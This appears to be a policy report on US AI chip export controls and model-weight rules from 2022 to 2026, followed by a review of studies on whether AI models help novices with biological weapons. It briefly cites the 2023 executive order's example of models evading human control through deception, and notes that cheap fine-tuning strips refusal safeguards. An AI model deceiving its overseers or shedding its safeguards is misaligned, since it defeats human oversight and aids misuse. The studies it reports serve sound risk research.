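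BIS later renamed this score total processing performance, or TPP, and refined the definition, but the arithmetic is the same for the chips discussed here. Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from changing the result by quoting a different precision. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, the same as one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip has different scores at different precisions, the highest one counts. BIS excluded the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data containing many zeros, which a chip can skip.

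Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4 per cent above the threshold. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS seems to have based the thresholds on this one chip, and Nvidia had already told investors that the August letter covered future products roughly equivalent to the A100. The H100 performs about 989 trillion such operations a second, for a score of about 15,800, and its links run at 900 gigabytes a second, so both chips needed a licence.

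BIS included link speed because chips do no useful work while they wait for data during training. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing just one. In November 2022 Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and in March 2023 it announced the H800, a similar version of the H100. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China without a licence even though the chip's processing score was more than three times the threshold.

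Slowing the links between chips by a third can slow training only slightly. Suppose a training step takes nine seconds of calculation and one second of communication at 600 gigabytes a second. At 400, communication takes 1.5 seconds, so the step takes 10.5 seconds instead of 10, or 5 per cent longer. The slowdown is larger if the chips communicate more, and smaller if engineers overlap calculation and communication. BIS reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it wrote that some chips outside the 2022 control offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

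Chinese companies had about a year to buy these chips legally. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. It also published the weights, so anyone with the hardware to run the model could benefit from DeepSeek's access to those chips.

### The 2023 test and the H20

BIS released its revision on 17 October 2023, after receiving 43 comments on the original rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from the chip test and replaced it with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (Only silicon made with the more advanced, three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area.) A data-centre chip now falls into the stricter class, 3A090.a, if it has either:

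- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

A less powerful class, 3A090.b, covers data-centre chips with either:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

An exporter may ship chips in this second class to China after notifying BIS, which has 25 days to object, but not for military use or to military users.

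The density test is meant to stop a buyer from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,650 each have a combined TPP of 4,950, although none reaches 4,800 alone. If each measures 250 square millimetres, its density is 6.6 and it falls into the stricter class. A designer could avoid this by spreading the same performance over 600 square millimetres, which lowers the density to 2.75, but each unit of computing power would then use more than twice as much silicon and cost more to make. The density test doesn't restrict a chip with a TPP of 1,500, however small it is, so a buyer could still combine four of them for a total of 6,000.

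The table below applies both tests to Nvidia's published specifications. The chip area is 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the other three chips.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 test | Performance density | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | 6.0 | Licence needed |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Passes | 6.0 | Licence needed |
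| H100 | about 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | 19.4 | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 989 | about 15,800 | 400 | Passes | 19.4 | Licence needed |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Passes | 2.9 | Passes |

Nvidia responded to the revision with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 needs a licence only if its density is at least 3.2. The H20's density is 2.9, because it uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with most of the computing power unavailable. The revised rule no longer counted link speed, so Nvidia could restore the links to 900 gigabytes a second. It also gave the H20 more and faster memory than the original H100.

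These choices made the H20 poor value for training but good value for inference. When a model generates text, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so faster memory can matter more than faster arithmetic. BIS had written both tests with training in mind, and neither measured memory. The H20 stayed outside the licence requirement until April 2025, and the Trump administration agreed to license it that summer.

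BIS tried to avoid restricting ordinary consumer electronics. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800. For those above that level, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, exporters to China can use the same 25-day notification. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model, because gaming cards are awkward to connect in large numbers. It offers little protection against someone running a downloaded model of moderate size, which may need only a few gaming cards.

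The revision also restricted some of the ways Chinese companies could get around the rule through other countries. BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China. BIS did not restrict the renting of computing power, though it said it was worried about the practice and asked for advice on how to respond.

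### How the reasons widened in 2023

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described AI mainly as one of the things that China's computers could run. In the 2023 revision, it treated the trained model as a danger in its own right. BIS wrote in the introduction that advanced AI models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems. In section C, which explains the new controls, it expressed concern that "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" could improve both the design and the "execution" of weapons of mass destruction. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.

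BIS added cyberattacks to its reasons in the same section. It listed the uses of frontier models that it thought had the most potential in advanced warfare, including uncrewed combat systems, target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and, last, "cyber attacks". This was a real but small change from 2022. BIS did not explain how a model would help an attacker, or by how much, and it presented cyberattack as one more thing that a modern military does. It did not name biological weapons in either passage.

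BIS's concern was still the Chinese state. It wrote that China wanted these models in order to surpass the military capability of the United States and its allies, and cited the intelligence community's annual threat assessment on China's progress in AI. It also said the 2022 controls were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described in his September 2022 speech. The licensing policy for the newly added countries fits this account. Officials would generally presume approval for a Saudi or Vietnamese buyer with no Chinese parent, since the stated concern was that chips would be sent on to China. If BIS had been worried about what local criminals or extremists might do with AI, it would have needed to examine local buyers more closely.

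One exchange in the public comments comes close to the misuse argument. A commenter who supported the 2022 rule warned that without monitoring, dangerous people could get hold of AI and supercomputers and threaten the whole world. The bureau replied in two words that it agreed. This suggests that officials did not reject the idea, but such a short reply to a supportive comment is weak evidence of a policy, and nothing in the thresholds or the choice of countries reflects the idea.

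The 2023 revision is therefore best read as a broader version of the state-rivalry argument. It also supplied a premise that the misuse argument needs, which is that a trained model can help design a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Officials who accept that premise have reason to ask who else might use such a model. President Biden signed an executive order on AI less than two weeks after BIS released the revision.

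### Allied controls, memory and China's response

The American equipment controls needed matching ones from Japan and the Netherlands, and the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for its more advanced immersion lithography machines in September. Neither government named China in its rules.

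The delay gave Chinese chipmakers time to buy machines. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch lithography company, rose from 24 per cent in the second quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said that it was filling older orders, largely for machines that make less advanced chips, so it is unclear how much of the rise was stockpiling. The Dutch government tightened its licensing again in September 2024 to cover two older models.

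On 2 December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed next to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron. Huawei and other Chinese designers needed it for their own AI chips, so withholding it could limit Chinese production even where a factory could make the processor. The controls covered memory with a bandwidth above two gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a threshold that BIS said every stack then in production exceeded. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List that day.

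The memory control applied to stacks sold separately. If a manufacturer had already packaged the memory with a processor, the processor's rating determined whether the product needed a licence. Nvidia could therefore keep selling China the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while Huawei could no longer legally import the same kind of memory for a competing chip. This was consistent with trying to hold back China's chip industry, but it did much less to limit the computing power available in China for running models.

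China's first formal response was a complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for trade judges. In May 2023 Chinese regulators barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, saying they posed a security risk. From August 2023 China required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in radar, fibre optics and some specialised chips. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium. The day after BIS announced the memory controls, China banned exports of both metals, along with antimony, to the United States.

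## The 2023 executive order and the January 2025 diffusion rule

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks a formal reason for federal action on AI. It required developers to report on their most powerful models but did not restrict chip sales. In its January 2025 diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the same dangers when it introduced a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips and the first US export control on model weights.

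### How the order defined a dangerous model

The key term in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of the order, is "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights), and developers must have trained it on broad data that suits it to many contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify until it does. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

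- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

The weapons example describes help for people without training, whoever they work for. A state weapons laboratory already employs experts, so this help matters most to small groups and individuals. The cyber example is broader, because a model that finds software flaws automatically would help government hackers as well as criminals.

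A model met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Paul Scharre of CNAS (2023) explained that a few hundred dollars of extra training can often remove such safeguards. That cost is for an attacker who already has the model's weights, which is one reason officials later tried to control them.

### The reporting thresholds

Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training runs, who held the model weights and what protected them from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, developers had to include the results of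 any tests of whether a model could help "non-state actors" develop biological weapons, or could find software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Developers did not need permission to train or release a model. Critics still objected that Congress had passed the Act to secure military supplies and Biden was stretching it to supervise software. Supporters could point out that the government already used the Act to survey industry, and that the reports resembled those surveys.

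The White House required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, RNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The Commerce Department could revise both figures. If the chips do useful work 40 per cent of the time, 10²⁶ operations would take 32,000 H100s about three months, a run only a few companies could manage. A well-funded research institute could manage 10²³ operations, which would take 100 H100s a month.

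Biden did not explain the lower biological threshold, but a possible reason is that biological models take less computation to train. ESM3, a large protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of 10²⁶, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed it. Most of the text used to train a general language model also has nothing to do with biology, so a specialised model may reach a worrying ability with far fewer operations.

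The lower threshold fits the order's definition poorly, because a model trained only on protein sequences lacks broad training data and works in few contexts. The threshold also does not depend on which organisms the data came from, so a large model of plant proteins would have crossed it, while a small one trained on viruses that infect people might not have.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a model that could be useful for malicious hacking. He relied on emergency powers over foreign cyberattacks. The provisional threshold was again 10²⁶ training operations, on a cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The department proposed the rules in January 2024 but had not finalized them when Biden left office.

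### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence usually has to order DNA from a company that makes it. Biden told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework for screening these orders. Under the version OSTP published in April 2024, companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Biden also told agencies that fund life-science research to require their grant holders to buy DNA only from companies that follow the framework, and told the Department of Homeland Security to test how well the screening works.

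This policy suits the misuse argument better than limits on computing do. It applies no matter which AI model a person has used, if any, and it targets a physical step that a chatbot cannot carry out. But only buyers with federal research money had to use a supplier that screened orders, so a privately funded buyer could look for one that did not. Companies also vouched for their own compliance. A check against known sequences may miss a sequence that somebody has redesigned to look different but work the same way.

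### How misuse became a reason for chip controls

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The Republican Party had promised in its platform to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation. A week before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security had carried much of the order's reasoning into an export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule.

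BIS supported the rule with three documents that Biden had commissioned in the order: the Department of Homeland Security's April 2024 report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, a Commerce Department report on open-weight models, and a national security memorandum, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the memorandum, Biden told the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

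In its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributed three dangers to "malicious actors": developing chemical or biological weapons, conducting powerful cyber operations, and abusing human rights through mass surveillance and other means. In the rule, BIS (2025) wrote that limits on large chip exports could keep advanced models from "malicious state and non-state actors". It gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains a model's weights and so gains permanent use of everything the model can do. BIS had not made a similar argument in the 2022 rule.

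The rivalry with China remained central. BIS said that its earlier rules were based on the danger of even small numbers of chips reaching certain countries' military and intelligence services. The new rule dealt with large numbers of chips going to other countries, which might use them to train frontier models or let them pass to China. None of the four officials quoted in the press release mentioned biological weapons or cyberattacks. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, spoke of "foreign adversaries". Jake Sullivan spoke of the duty to "preserve and extend American AI leadership", although he also mentioned malicious actors.

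BIS also described the biological danger loosely, as a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences that gives non-experts protocols and helps them fix failed experiments. Written laboratory advice usually comes from general language models, whereas specialised sequence models mainly help people who already know how to use their output. The difference matters for a control based on chips because the two kinds of model need very different amounts of computing power.

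### Country groups and chip caps

BIS required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then divided countries into three groups. The most favoured group included the United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The most restricted group included China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, together with Macau, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for them. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states, were in a middle group with limits on the quantity of chips they could buy.

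BIS stated the limits in total processing performance (TPP), the measure from the 2023 revision. The table below converts them to H100 equivalents by dividing by the H100's TPP of about 15,800.

| Route for buyers in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales to a whole country, total for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
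| The same, after a security agreement with the US government | up to 1.58 billion | up to 100,000 |
| One approved data-centre company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The limits are measured in total processing performance (TPP), so they allow fewer chips as chips improve. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country's basic allocation would have covered only about 22,000 of them.

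Small orders and purchases by approved data-centre companies did not count towards the country's allocation. A company from the favoured group of countries could apply for a single approval to build data centres in many countries. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power inside the favoured group and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

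To be approved, data-centre operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and disclose business ties to military or government bodies in embargoed countries. An approved company opening another data centre under the multi-country scheme had to tell BIS 180 days before sending chips there. Companies in the favoured group that bought without a licence had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold for weights.

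These conditions address theft and resale, the most likely ways for a terrorist group or a hostile government to obtain someone else's frontier model. The caps on quantity do less to prevent misuse. A buyer using the small-order exemption could train a model with 10²³ operations, the executive order's biological threshold, in less than two days on 1,700 H100s. A country that put its whole basic allocation into one data centre could reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months. BIS wrote that government experts expected models trained at that scale to "significantly reduce the barriers" to dangerous activities.

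BIS did not claim that the caps would prevent such models altogether. It set the limits for approved companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing clusters it expected leading developers to need. A fixed lag directly fits the argument for controls based on rivalry between states. It helps against misuse only if people use the delay to prepare. BIS said the delay would let officials understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread.

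### The control on model weights

Law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes the diffusion rule as the first to control exports of AI model weights. A new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS set a presumption of denial for licences outside the favoured group of countries. Companies based in that group could store weights in most of the world without a licence if they took specified security measures. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models that foreign developers trained on chips made with American technology.

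The rule did not restrict the use of models over the internet. A customer in Brazil could still send questions to an American model stored in the United States, because the weights never left the developer's data centre. This distinction makes sense for preventing misuse, since the developer can still cut off an abusive customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose a count of operations as its measure because performance tends to rise with the computing power used in training, and because developers set a computing budget before they begin. People can therefore know in advance which models will fall under the control, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. BIS admitted that better measures might appear and promised to consider them.

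BIS also had a practical reason for choosing 10²⁶. It wrote that smaller models had already shown "concerning capabilities", but that controlling them would achieve little because their weights were stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It therefore set the threshold where a control might still work, even if the danger began lower. BIS also left out the order's lower threshold for biological models. Developers could export a model like ESM3 anywhere without a licence, even though Biden had considered models of its size worth reporting.

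The 10²⁶ figure is still in use, though both Biden measures have ended. California used it in its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

### The exemption for open-weight models

BIS left published weights uncontrolled because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. Small research groups use open models to study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, and small companies adapt them for work such as translation.

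BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because stealing its weights would give little uplift to someone who could download a better model.

But the exemption has a serious flaw as protection against misuse, because the control on weights covers fewer closed models as the best open model improves. If a developer published a model equal to the best closed ones, a terrorist group could download it and gain the permanent access that BIS had warned about, and BIS would stop controlling almost every closed model. BIS promised to monitor the risks of open models and consider further action, but the rule included no measures that would take effect if those risks grew.

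On 20 January 2025, a week after BIS announced the rule, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well as o1, a leading closed model from OpenAI, on mathematics and coding tests. R1 was a further-trained version of V3, whose main training run took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 3 per cent of the threshold. An American company that wanted to export a closed model of similar ability could have argued that R1's release meant it no longer needed a licence.

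The best defence of exempting open-weight models is that export law offers no good alternative. Officials can ask where a company is sending a private file, but a file on a public website is available everywhere, so they would have to stop the developer from publishing it. A ban on publication would raise free speech questions under the US Constitution, and it would not bind a Chinese developer outside American jurisdiction. This is a good reason not to attempt the control, but it means the rule does not cover open-weight models, even though BIS justified it partly by what terrorists might do with weights.

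### Objections from companies and governments

Nvidia was the most prominent corporate critic of the rule, according to Kharon, which sells research on sanctions and trade risk. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, argued that the rule would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers and make America less competitive without making it safer. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that officials had rushed out a major change days before a new president took office, without meaningful advice from industry. It warned that foreign competitors would take the markets American firms lost.

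The complaint about gaming computers was weak, because BIS had widened an existing exception so that companies could send chips not meant for data centres to any country in the middle group without a licence. BIS also noted that companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025 and could comment until then. This partly met the association's objection about timing, although commenting on a finished rule is less useful than helping to shape a draft.

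The warning about lost markets is harder to assess. BIS offered the exemptions and approved-company schemes because it accepted that American security depends on technological leadership and that US developers may need large clusters abroad. Whether the caps would do more than reduce American firms' sales depended on how many comparable chips Chinese suppliers could spare for export.

Governments in the middle group objected to being there. The rule left 17 of the European Union's 27 members outside the favoured group, and two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that every member should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. BIS had said that to be in the favoured group, a government must have measures to stop advanced technology from reaching prohibited users, and its companies must be likely to use AI in ways that serve shared security interests. It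 did not explain why Poland, a NATO ally, did not qualify.

Some companies wanted changes rather than repeal. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked the Trump administration to drop the caps for middle-group countries but keep security standards for data centres. The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule but wanted BIS to lower the threshold for the small-order exemption, because smugglers could split a large purchase among many buyers. The exemption required each buyer to certify its purchases and buy directly from the exporter, but BIS did not limit the number of buyers in a country.

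### The decision not to enforce the rule

The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the rule would keep motivating Trump's officials. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the administration said it would rescind the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it.

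The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two main reasons for rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Neither reason contradicts the claim that advanced models could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks. BIS promised a replacement, but *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, a note to clients from the law firm Baker McKenzie, pointed out that the provisions remained in the regulations for the time being.

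BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), one dealt with chips used to train AI models, another with preventing diversion, and the last with China's own advanced chips. The training guidance relied on the regulations' catch-all controls, which depend on what an exporter knows, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule*. A company may need a licence if it knows a customer will train a model for work on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence on behalf of China or another embargoed country. The guidance preserved some of the concern about weapons but again tied it to hostile states.

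### What the Trump administration kept

The administration continued to act on biological and cyber misuse, mostly through measures unrelated to chips. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order restricting federal funding for dangerous experiments on pathogens. He also told OSTP to revise or replace Biden's DNA-screening framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a new framework.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre kept its testing mission, with more attention to foreign competitors, whose AI systems Lutnick asked it to examine for hidden access points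 and other security flaws.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It proposed going further than Biden on DNA screening by requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and by enforcing this instead of trusting suppliers' own statements. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, who might otherwise try one company after another.

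In the plan, the White House argued for chip controls on the grounds that computing power is a source of economic and military strength that the United States should deny to foreign adversaries. It proposed better enforcement, including ways to verify where exported chips are, and encouraged developers to publish open-weight models. In effect, the administration separated the two arguments that BIS had combined in January. Chip controls would serve the rivalry with China, while model testing and DNA screening would address misuse.

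Trump returned cyber misuse to the centre of presidential policy on 2 June 2026, when he signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, which collects signals intelligence and protects government networks, decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model for 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

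The Congressional Research Service finds that some of the order's tasks are similar to those in Biden's, but notes that it does not impose licensing or compulsory approval. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds that the arrangement depends on companies choosing to take part. It also says some people want Congress to set lasting standards for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because a later president can revoke an executive order.

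## Evidence on AI and biological weapons

BIS relied on government experts' expectations when it wrote in the January 2025 diffusion rule that models trained with 10²⁶ operations would lower the barriers to dangerous activities. The best-known public experiments had found little or no uplift from 2023 models. Researchers have since run a large laboratory trial, and developers have begun to report that their models could help someone make a known biological weapon.

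### What the early studies measured

Two studies from January 2024 tested whether chat models help people more than the internet does. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, tested planning. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers such as a doomsday cult. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two models available in summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, which experts in biology and security scored from 1 to 9. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a gap small enough to be chance (p = 0.64). The experts judged none of the plans good enough to carry out.

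Twelve teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect, especially as a team's skills seemed to matter more than access to a model. One of the models also refused many questions, so the experiment partly measured its safeguards. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND may have overstated the result by concluding that language models did not increase the risk of an attack, since the teams had only written plans.

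The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested whether GPT-4 improves access to information about creating biological threats. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about five stages of the process. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, which may account for some of their larger gain. OpenAI also noted that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

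Neither study covered laboratory work, which is one stage where real attempts have failed. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, or roughly 0.02 per cent. The median death toll of the biological attacks was zero.

### A trial in a working laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on physical laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,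 with the safety filters switched off.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a stand-in for a dangerous virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), so the measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8 per cent and reversed the result. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about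 2.6.

Few people finished, because they had to succeed at every core task. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains, the chances multiply. Someone with a 40 per cent chance at each of three independent tasks has a 6.4 per cent chance of completing all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

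Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial does not show that the models helped. It also does not rule out a modest benefit, such as a factor of 1.5 or 2, but it makes a very large one, such as a fivefold increase, unlikely for these models and these users. Hong and colleagues added this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

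Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. A larger share of the group with models got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and that group successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. In a longer trial, some of this progress might have turned into finished work.

### Why the models did not help more

One common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning physical skills that people learn from practice rather than text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chat model, which fits this explanation. But 55 per cent of the participants with only the internet succeeded at growing cells, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected for a task thought to require such skills.

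Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial less reassuring, because developers can make models more accurate. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already argued that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed for a bomb. That case is only suggestive because it involves explosives rather than living organisms, but the cell-growing result is consistent with their argument.

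Users may also get less help from a model than it can give. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on SecureBio's test of practical virology problems, human experts averaged 22 per cent, novices using models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Some of the gap between the novices and the models alone may come from comparing different models. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong.

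Novices gain far more from AI when they can do the whole task on a computer. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at the data company Scale AI, and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology questions and problems to solve on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Most also said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Trials of beginners may therefore leave out the people AI helps most.

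The laboratory trial is also becoming dated. Its participants began with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. One of its senior authors, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), said the result had surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. He also warned that the trial addressed only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work, and suggested repeating such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a frontier developer. No published laboratory trial has yet tested novices with 2026 models.

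### What developers say about their own models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with limited training make a biological weapon. Anthropic had run a trial in which participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Those using Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those with only the internet, and those using the smaller Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

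OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its next models might reach its "High" level in biology, defined as "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" (quoted in Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*). In July the company applied the safeguards for that level to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Both companies called these measures precautions, and neither claimed to have proved that its model could give a novice that much help.

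Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, defines the two thresholds Anthropic now uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

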